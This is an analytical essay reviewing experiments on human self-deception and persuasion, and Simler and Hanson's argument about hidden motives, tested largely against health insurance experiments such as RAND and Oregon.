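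In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) studied people's beliefs about themselves. They gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test of 30 questions. Each person then wrote an essay to convince strangers that they had done well, and estimated their real score, earning a bonus if the estimate was accurate. Half wrote the essay first and half estimated their score first, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

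The people who wrote the essay first estimated that they had answered 23.2 questions correctly on average, against 22.5 in the other group. Both groups had actually scored just under 24, so the higher estimate was more accurate. Participants' estimates of how they compared with other people fit the theory better. Those who wrote the essay first believed they had beaten 73% of the others, against 70% in the other group, and both figures were about 20 percentage points too high.

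Some participants could also choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, against 67% among those about to estimate their score, who were paid for accuracy. The gap arose because the people paid for accuracy checked answers they were less likely to have got right, not because of a search for good news by the essay writers, whose questions were a fair sample of their test. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 students, the essay writers did choose a flattering sample, scoring about 12 points higher on it than on the test overall.

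Readers guessed slightly higher scores for people who had written the essay first. Soldà and colleagues could attribute this to the writers' confidence only by assuming that the order of the tasks affected the essays in no other way. But someone who has just tried to estimate their score accurately may write a more modest essay for that reason alone. The abstract of the published version accordingly describes the evidence on persuasion as "suggestive".

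### Interviews in Munich

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele separated the two parts of the theory more cleanly in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a ten-minute intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. The experimenters put them in anonymous groups of four and told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers they had done well. They told the other half, the controls, nothing about interviews.

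Each participant then privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters offered a €3 prize and asked what chance of winning it in a lottery would be as good as winning it if they were in the top two. A computer then picked the lottery's chance of winning at random. If that chance was higher than the participant's answer, the participant played the lottery. Otherwise, they won the prize if they were in the top two. Someone who believes their chance is 60% does best by saying 60%, because a higher answer would sometimes make them turn down a better lottery.

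Contestants put their chance at 62.0% on average, and controls at 57.8%. If the interviews had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty (P = 0.049). Without one control, who had put their chance at 5%, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated this part with 400 people and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (P = 0.006), which makes the finding much more secure.

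Exactly two people in each group of four are in the top two, so accurate answers would average 50%. In the main experiment, the controls were 7.8 points too confident with nobody to persuade, and the prospect of an interview added 4.2 points. In the second experiment, the controls were 4.4 points too confident, and the prospect of an interview added 6.4. Having an audience clearly increased overconfidence, but much of it was there without one. Trivers could answer that people bring to the laboratory a habit formed over a lifetime of persuading others.

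The €3 prize gave people little reason to avoid small exaggerations. If the computer was equally likely to draw any probability, someone who overstated their true belief by 4.2 percentage points lost an average of about a quarter of a cent (0.042² ÷ 2 × €3). But the answers were confidential, so contestants had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The second experiment also tested for other motives, such as wanting to seem consistent to the experimenter or to feel less guilty about lying, and produced no evidence of them.

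To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele had to vary contestants' confidence without changing anything else about them. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn, which held 15 black balls and 5 red for those in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. A black ball suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but a quarter of the balls in each urn were misleading, so contestants who had done equally well could differ in confidence purely by luck.

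The controls then became interviewers. Each sat opposite a contestant, who said one sentence giving their chance of being in the top two. The interviewer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture. Interviewers earned money for correctly judging who had done well. Each extra point of a contestant's private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was still 0.29 after accounting for the number the contestant had said aloud, so interviewers seem to have also picked up something in the contestant's voice or manner.

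At that rate, the 4.2 points of confidence that contestants gained from expecting an interview would raise an interviewer's estimate by about 1.3 points (4.2 × 0.32). This estimate combines two stages of the study that measured different things. In the interview stage, the extra confidence came from a ball, and a contestant who believed a misleading ball was responding sensibly to bad evidence. The stage shows that a sincere mistake can persuade, but not that confidence people create themselves works equally well. It also had no group of contestants who privately doubted themselves but were told to act confident, so it cannot show that believing persuades better than bluffing.

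Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. If people deceive themselves to avoid showing signs of lying, real confidence should matter more to trained listeners. However, the randomisation failed, and very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate confidence from performance. The trained interviewers appeared to recognise good performers and ignore confidence, but the data are too weak to count against Trivers.

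### Debating competitions

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake and little practice at persuading. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 experienced debaters at four international tournaments, where they competed for status and were randomly assigned a side to argue. They had 15 minutes to prepare and filled in a survey just before they spoke.

One debate was on a motion to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had to estimate how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, brought their country more disadvantages than advantages. Across all the motions, debaters arguing in favour rated factual claims that supported the motion as about 7 points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more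 confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. There was no clear difference between the two sides in how debaters divided money between charities.

After the debaters had heard the other side for an hour, the gaps were still about 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce them, which makes it less likely that the debaters were just answering carelessly. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results. Controlling for the debaters' beliefs at the start of the tournament reduced the gap in factual beliefs only from 7.2 to 6.2 points.

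The effects were about a fifth as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory studies of people arguing an assigned position. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easy to sway. The Munich interviews had produced an effect similar in size to that in the debates.

Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they drew received higher scores, as Trivers would expect. Brunetti and colleagues could not rerun that analysis because releasing individual scores would have identified the debaters. A simpler explanation for the result is that people who already lean towards a position probably know more arguments for it.

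The tournaments are good evidence that having to persuade changes what people believe, but they fit Trivers's explanation badly. The judges know that sides are assigned at random, so a debater who privately disagrees with her speech has no lie to hide. Schwardmann and colleagues found that beliefs shifted partly because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this when they judged the facts. In the same way, a lawyer who spends a week looking for evidence that a client is innocent may come to believe it, whether or not the belief helps in court.

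### How hard listeners are to fool

The 1976 argument also depends on listeners often being able to tell when someone is lying. In a 2006 review of laboratory research, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If a self-deceived speaker is as believable as an honest one, sincerity raises the chance of being believed by 8 percentage points. For a prize worth 100 units, self-deception would then bring a net benefit only if the mistakes it caused did less than 8 units of harm.

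Von Hippel and Trivers replied that such experiments understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. The liars are usually strangers telling lies of little consequence, and the listeners cannot question them. A wife who has known her husband for years can compare his story with his habits, ask about the details and notice if he struggles to answer. This is a reasonable objection to the 54% figure, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Knowing someone well also makes it easier to check the claim itself, and a husband's sincerity won't persuade a wife who has seen a bank statement that contradicts him.

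Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, tested whether listeners are easier to fool when the message flatters them. In their online experiment in Peru, 317 people took an intelligence test and then guessed a rank from 1 to 10. Some guessed their own rank on the test, and others guessed a random number. Another participant, who knew the true rank, sent each of them a message. In some sessions the sender earned more if the guess was high, and in others if it was low. Everyone knew about these incentives.

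Good news from the sender shifted people's guesses by about two ranks, but no more when the rank measured their intelligence. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.71 ranks, so it could have missed a smaller one. The null result counts against the idea that people will believe any compliment, even from someone with an obvious reason to flatter them. It barely tests Trivers's theory, in which the self-deceived person does the persuading. The messages were also just numbers, so people could not judge a sender's sincerity from voice or face.

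### When confidence backfires

In the Munich experiment, interviewers met each contestant only once, and nobody had to deal with the consequences afterward. In a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2011) objected that biased beliefs can make people worse at getting their message across and do more damage to their relationships. For example, a man who believes his own excuses will keep defending them after everyone else has realized they are false.

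Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019) had participants judge possible advisers or collaborators who were either overconfident or cautious, and then told them how well these people had done. Overconfidence made a good first impression. After learning the results, participants thought less of people who had made overconfident claims than of cautious people. But those who had shown the same confidence only through their manner kept their advantage, perhaps because a confident manner involves no definite claim that the results can contradict.

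This only partly answers Mercier's objection. Tenney and colleagues compared overconfident people with cautious ones, but Trivers's theory also depends on whether people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues, which found that people who rate themselves too highly impress others at a first meeting but that the benefit fades. Our ancestors probably met the same people repeatedly, so such a brief advantage is a weak basis for an evolutionary explanation.

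### Adaptation or by-product

Even if self-deception helps people persuade, it may not have evolved for that reason. In *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. For example, the ability to choose what to attend to is generally useful, but it also lets people avoid unwelcome evidence. Mercier likewise attributed the biases that von Hippel and Trivers had collected to people's tendency to think well of themselves, their habit of looking for reasons that support their own side and their lack of access to their unconscious minds.

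Julie Huang and John Bargh (2011) proposed that self-deception arises because an active goal directs attention and memory towards whatever serves it, whether or not the person notices. Someone who wants to win €15 by seeming clever will remember the puzzles that went well. This account predicts the rise in confidence in the Munich experiment as well as Trivers's theory does, without assuming a mechanism that evolved for deceiving others.

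People also flatter themselves when they have nobody to persuade. Zoë Chance and colleagues (2011) gave some participants a test with the answers printed at the end. These participants scored well, then overestimated how they would do on another test without answers, even when wrong predictions lost them money. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra report that the predictions were even more inflated when participants could earn a certificate for their score. A theory that explains self-deception by its effect on others has difficulty explaining the inflation without a certificate. The certificate could have increased the inflation either by giving people something to show others or by making them feel proud.

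Some by-product accounts fit the evidence better than others. If belief changes because people collect one-sided arguments, it should change most when they have to make a case, as the debaters did. But the Munich contestants also became more confident, and they only had to say one sentence. They may have rehearsed reasons anyway, but their confidence is easier to explain if their goal biased their memory.

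Costello and colleagues (2026) defended evolutionary hypotheses in general against the charge that no evidence could refute them. Trivers's theory predicts that the contestants in Munich would be more confident than the controls and that confidence would impress the interviewers, and either prediction could have failed. But a refutable theory can still predict the same results as its rivals, and Huang and Bargh would also have expected the contestants' confidence to rise.

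A better test would vary how much sincerity helps while keeping the goal the same. Trivers's theory predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they expect to face a listener than when they only send a written claim, because a liar has fewer ways to give himself away in writing. Existing results lean this way. The effect on private belief was 0.31 standard deviations in the Munich study, where people expected an interview, and 0.11 in the study by Soldà and colleagues, where they had written essays. But the two studies also differed in their tests, rewards and kinds of participant, any of which might explain the gap.

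## Simler and Hanson on hidden motives in everyday life and institutions (2018 to 2026)

Researchers in the persuasion experiments could check people's beliefs about their performance against a test score. There is no such test for why a man gives to charity or takes his mother to hospital, so people have more room to be wrong about their motives. Simler and Hanson (2018), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, argued that motives are the most important thing people deceive themselves about, and that hospitals, schools and charities make more sense once we allow for this. The elephant is the selfishness that people are reluctant to notice in themselves.

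### The argument

People who openly put themselves first would often do well in the competition for status, mates and allies if others let them. Others usually don't, because human groups have norms against boasting, flattery and other selfish conduct, and people punish those who break them. Simler and Hanson point out that many of these norms concern intentions. The same compliment is kind if the speaker means it and flattery if he wants a favour.

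A selfish person is therefore safer with a good pretext, because an accuser then has to prove what was in his mind. He is safer still if he doesn't know about the selfish motive, because he then can't give it away. This last step applies Trivers's theory to motives.

The argument assumes that people enforce norms reliably enough for pretexts to be worth the trouble. In an online *Book Review*, one reader asked whether people prefer allies who stand up for what is right, since a clever ally might not waste effort enforcing norms. But people make excuses even for small lapses, which suggests they expect others to judge them.

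Simler and Hanson used Kurzban's ideas of mental modules and a press secretary to explain how people could act on a motive without knowing it. They also described a milder habit, "self-discretion", in which the mind gives damaging information little attention but doesn't replace it with anything false. Someone who wants the upper hand in a conversation may feel uneasy until she gets it and then lose interest, without ever becoming fully aware of the wish. This is plausible, and it fits Trivers's broad 2011 definition of self-deception because her mind keeps unwelcome information out of consciousness. But she need not believe anything false, and she might admit the motive as soon as a friend suggested it.

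Simler and Hanson also drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied situations in which people gain by limiting themselves. When two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by throwing away his steering wheel, provided the other driver sees him do it. By the same reasoning, a false belief is useful only if it affects how other people act. Simler and Hanson therefore rejected the view that people deceive themselves to protect their self-esteem. They compared such self-deception to trying to warm a cold house by pointing a hair dryer at the thermostat, a comparison close to Pinker's point about the altered thermometer.

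Their direct evidence that self-deception is beneficial is thin. They cited a study in which swimmers more prone to self-deception did better in a qualifying race. According to Nintil's *it is about signaling! :)*, a long blog review of the book, the study had only 40 participants and used a questionnaire that scores people as more self-deceived if they say they are never angry. Simler and Hanson also cited a study of how well patients remembered their cholesterol results. About 45% remembered a healthier level than they'd had and 24% remembered a worse one, but 89% correctly remembered whether their risk was low, medium or high, which was the part that mattered for their health.

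### Signalling and institutions

Many of the hidden motives in the book involve signalling, which means acting in a way that shows others a quality one has or wants to seem to have. A signal is informative when it is harder to send for people who lack the quality. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that employers pay 100 units over a career to people they think are diligent and 60 to everyone else, but cannot observe diligence directly. The effort of earning a degree is as bad as losing 20 units of pay for a diligent student and 50 for a lazy one. The diligent student gains by taking the degree, since 100 − 20 = 80 is more than 60, but the lazy student would end up with only 100 − 50 = 50 and is better off without it. Employers can therefore treat the degree as a sign of diligence even if the students learned nothing.

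Trivers and Kurzban had mostly explained the behavior of individuals. Simler and Hanson mainly added the claim that institutions serve hidden motives alongside their official purposes. A hospital or university can flourish by supplying, under a respectable name, something people want but would rather not admit to wanting. To argue this for a particular institution, Simler and Hanson listed facts that its stated purpose fails to explain and then proposed a hidden motive that would explain them.

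### Medicine as a display of care

Simler and Hanson explained much of medicine as a way of showing concern, like a parent's kiss on a scraped knee, which shows the child that someone cares but doesn't heal the knee. Someone who pays for a relative's treatment, or urges him to see a specialist, shows that she will stand by him, and she may earn his loyalty in return. If people want this from medicine, they will prefer care that is visible and costly, and will not worry much about whether it works.

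This would explain why people paid doctors for centuries when many treatments did nothing or made them worse, and why patients take so little interest in how good their hospital is. When researchers offered survival rates at different hospitals to patients facing dangerous surgery, only 8% were willing to spend more than $50 on the information. But Nintil's reviewer pointed out that, in a study the book relied on, only 12% of patients had known before their operation that such figures existed, and 56% were interested once they heard of them. Ignorance therefore explains part of the lack of interest, although many patients were still not interested after learning that the figures existed.

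The most important puzzle is that people who get more medicine do not seem to be healthier. Simler and Hanson accepted that vaccines, emergency care and many other treatments save lives. They asked whether extra care improves health, for example whether $7,000 of care a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does. Regions that spend more on medicine seem to gain little from it, but they may differ in other ways, so Simler and Hanson turned to randomised experiments.

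### The RAND Health Insurance Experiment

*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarised the best known of these. Between 1971 and 1982, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited 2,750 families with more than 7,700 members, all under 65, and randomly assigned them to insurance plans. Some families got all their care free. Others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit that was lower for poorer families. Another group got free care from a medical cooperative. Families took part for three to five years.

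People with free care used much more of it. Those who paid a share saw a doctor one or two fewer times a year and had 20% fewer hospital stays. Compared with the free plan, spending was about 20% lower among those who paid a quarter of their bills and about 30% lower among those who paid 95%. Yet in general the extra care did not make people healthier, and those who paid a share worried less about their health.

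The exceptions were among the poorest and sickest 6% of participants, who did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured. Their blood pressure was better controlled, their sight was slightly better, they were more likely to get needed dental care, and they had fewer serious symptoms. Keeler, Brook and colleagues (1985), in *How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment*, found that free care lowered diastolic blood pressure, the second figure in a reading, by 1.9 millimetres of mercury among people with hypertension. The reduction was 3.5 for those with low incomes and 1.1 for those with high incomes. Brook and colleagues projected that the improvement would reduce deaths among people with hypertension by about 10%.

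The experiment produced the puzzle that Simler and Hanson try to explain, but it doesn't favour their explanation. People who had to pay cut back on effective care about as much as on ineffective care, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. If they bought useless treatment because they thought it would work, their behaviour can be explained without a hidden motive.

### Later experiments

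In *Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that experiments of this kind can show very little about whether medicine works. Better insurance lowers someone's blood pressure only if he sees a doctor more, the doctor diagnoses the problem, the doctor treats it, and the treatment works. Few people go through all four steps because of their insurance, so even an excellent drug may barely change the group's average.

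Hanson had dismissed RAND's blood pressure result as probably due to chance. Its P value was 0.03, and about one of 30 measures would show a result that strong even if free care did nothing (30 × 0.03 = 0.9). Alexander replied that the improvement was largest among people with hypertension and among the poor, where free treatment should matter most. People with hypertension were also 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment if they had good insurance. Chance could also have produced this pattern, but that is much less likely.

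The Oregon experiment began in 2008, when the state had too few places in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. About two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) interviewed and examined 12,229 winners and losers for *The Oregon Experiment*. Winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24 percentage points, because many winners did not apply or did not qualify. The researchers therefore multiplied the differences between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect of Medicaid itself.

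Medicaid raised yearly spending on care by $1,172, or about 35%, but had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. The share of people who screened positive for depression fell from 30% to about 21%. Medicaid also nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills without significantly increasing antidepressant use, so less worry about money may explain as much of the fall in depression as treatment does.

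The blood sugar result illustrates Alexander's point. Medicaid increased the proportion of people taking diabetes drugs by 5.4 percentage points. In clinical trials, these drugs lower glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, by about one point, so the expected fall across the group is about 0.05 points (0.054 × 1). The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11, so the experiment could not distinguish drugs that work as well as the trials suggest from drugs that do nothing.

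The Oregon experiment did rule out some larger benefits. The researchers' summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, reports that the results exclude a fall in diastolic blood pressure of 6 to 9 millimetres, which earlier non-randomised research had attributed to Medicaid. That supports Hanson's claim that extra care does little for the average person. Some people may still benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) describes a reanalysis in which Medicaid improved blood pressure in one subgroup, an effect that was obscured in the average because it included people who did not benefit. The analysts found the subgroup by searching the data with a machine-learning method, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

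In the Indian state of Karnataka, researchers offered families free or cheaper hospital insurance and found no clear improvement in health over three and a half years. Hanson thought the result informative because the experiment covered 52,300 people and use of the insurance rose by 74% in the first 18 months. Alexander replied that the rise was significant only after counting effects that spread between neighbours, and that many families did not know how to use their insurance cards. If the families received little extra treatment, the experiment could not show whether extra treatment works.

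*Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) had a large enough sample to study deaths. The American tax authority had planned to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, but it ran out of money and wrote to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. The letters made people slightly more likely to get insurance. Over the next two years, there was one fewer death for every 1,648 previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64 who got a letter (P = 0.01). Goldin and his colleagues found no effect on deaths among children or younger adults.

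In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson objected that the result depended on the age range. The researchers tried five other ranges, which gave P values from 0.044 to 0.319. He also thought the effect was too large to believe. The main estimate was that each month of insurance reduced mortality by 10.1%. Over 24 months, that would make insured people about 1/13 as likely to die as uninsured people, since (1 − 0.101)²⁴ ≈ 1/13.

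Goldin replied in an email that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. He argued that including younger people was bound to blur the result, because they rarely die and the letters led fewer of them to buy insurance. He did not expect later months of insurance to help as much as the first few. He considered the evidence strong that insurance saves lives, but weak on how many. The two groups had the same death rate before the letters went out, and the gap then widened over time, which is unlikely to be random noise. The study is good evidence that some marginal care saves lives, but it cannot show how much of the rest is wasted.

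### Which half to cut

Alexander had first thought Hanson believed that medicine does not work at all, and he cited survival rates in response. The proportion of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20% in 1995 to 12.4% in 2015, even though the patients were 2.7 years older on average in 2015. Better food and sanitation can't easily explain why more people survive once they are ill. Hanson replied that he had never called all medicine useless. He had proposed cutting medicine in half in 2007, and said he would have proposed cutting all of it if he thought none of it worked.

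Alexander, in *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, then asked which half of medicine to cut. If nobody can tell good treatments from bad ones, a cut might remove antibiotics as easily as needless scans. If people can tell them apart, they should drop the bad ones, and most doctors would already agree with that. Hanson replied in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* that people could tell them apart by asking how Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, rates a treatment, whether small hospitals and low-spending regions use it, how strongly their doctor recommends it, and whether they would pay for it themselves. Alexander accepted this as a reasonable position close to his own, but still disagreed about the insurance experiments.

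Willingness to pay for a treatment is probably a poor test of its value. Goldin's email also recommended a study of 65-year-olds whose drug budgets under Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, depended on their month of birth. Mortality was 13.9% higher for each $100 less in monthly budget. The patients at greatest risk of a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

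Health economists fairly commonly believe that much medicine is wasted. In *Half Right* (Cato Unbound, 2007), a reply to Hanson's original proposal, Dana Goldman agreed that people had overstated the role of medicine. In *How Contrarian is the Hansonian View of Medicine?* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes David Cutler of Harvard as saying that savings could approach 50%. Alexander also accepted that lots of medicine is useless, and noted that Britain spends about half as much per person as the United States with similar results. Simler and Hanson explain the waste differently. The insurance experiments do not test their explanation, because they measure whether extra care makes people healthier, not why people want it.

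### Schooling and charity

Students are pleased when a teacher cancels a class, forget most of what they studied, and don't sit in on Stanford lectures for free, all of which is odd if they go to university to learn. Employers also pay far more for the last year of a degree than for the earlier years, although students probably don't learn far more in it. Signalling explains this premium, because someone who drops out a year early may seem unlikely to finish other things. It also explains why education raises one person's income more than it raises a whole country's, since a degree helps one applicant at the expense of others.

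Nintil's reviewer accepted that education is largely signalling, but did not think students were deceiving themselves. Students readily say they are at university to get a job. They welcome a cancelled class because they expect to cover the material faster later, and most do not know they could attend Stanford's lectures without enrolling. The earnings premium for finishing a degree is good evidence that the degree signals something, but a student who knows she is there for the certificate has no hidden motive. Public debate involves more pretence, since people there defend spending on universities as spending on learning.

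Simler and Hanson used the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond to discuss charity. Most people would ruin their shoes to save the child, but few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Few donors find out which charities do the most good. After Diana, Princess of Wales, died, people gave large sums to a fund in her name before they knew what it would do. Simler and Hanson argued that giving feels good partly because it wins approval, so donors respond more to social pressure and to people close by than to results.

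Nintil's reviewer objected that donors had never promised to do the most good. They say they want to help their own community, or to spare others an illness they have suffered, and the people who gave to Diana's fund presumably wanted to honour Diana. A donor is a hypocrite only if he falls short of an aim he professes. Even so, someone who gives money to fight cancer has reason to ask which charity fights it best, and the approval he gets for giving would explain why he doesn't ask.

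### Function, motive and the choice of cases

Nintil's reviewer argued that Simler and Hanson confuse function with motive. People have sex with contraception because they enjoy it, and it would be strange to call reproduction their real, hidden motive. A daughter who insists on a second opinion for her father may only want him to live, even if selection favoured such feelings because displays of care won allies.

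Simler and Hanson defined motives as the underlying causes of behaviour, conscious or not, and reasons as the explanations people give. When a daughter seeks treatment for her sick father, her motives in this sense could include both a present wish for credit and an evolutionary function she is unaware of. She can deceive herself about the wish, but merely being unaware of the function is not self-deception. If she wants credit, she would probably push harder for treatment when relatives are watching, whereas an audience would probably matter less if she only wants her father to recover. Even if she does want credit, she may know it, in which case she is not deceiving herself about it.

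The method also makes it easy to find cases that fit. Every institution has features that its stated purpose doesn't explain, and with enough possible motives to choose from, one will probably match. Nintil's reviewer attributed most of the medical puzzles to ignorance, lobbying by doctors and insurance that shields patients from the cost. The reviewer also suggested that if medicine were mainly a display of care, people would give each other blood tests for their birthdays and talk about their treatment as they do about their travels. These predictions seem false, although the reviewer chose them for that reason. Simler and Hanson could answer that such an obvious display would undermine the pretext, but that would make their theory almost impossible to test.

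In a passage that Nintil quotes, Simler and Hanson said their main goal was to show that hidden motives are "common and important", and more than a minor correction to the view that people mostly act for the reasons they give. They did not claim that people are entirely selfish, and they expected most readers to accept only about 70% of the book. Since they also held that institutions serve their official purposes, hidden motives are one cause among several in their account, and a life-saving operation does not refute that account. This modest claim is much easier to believe, but their list of puzzles cannot establish it. To show that hidden motives are more than a minor correction in medicine, they would have to estimate how much care people buy as a display and how much they buy out of fear, hope or ignorance.
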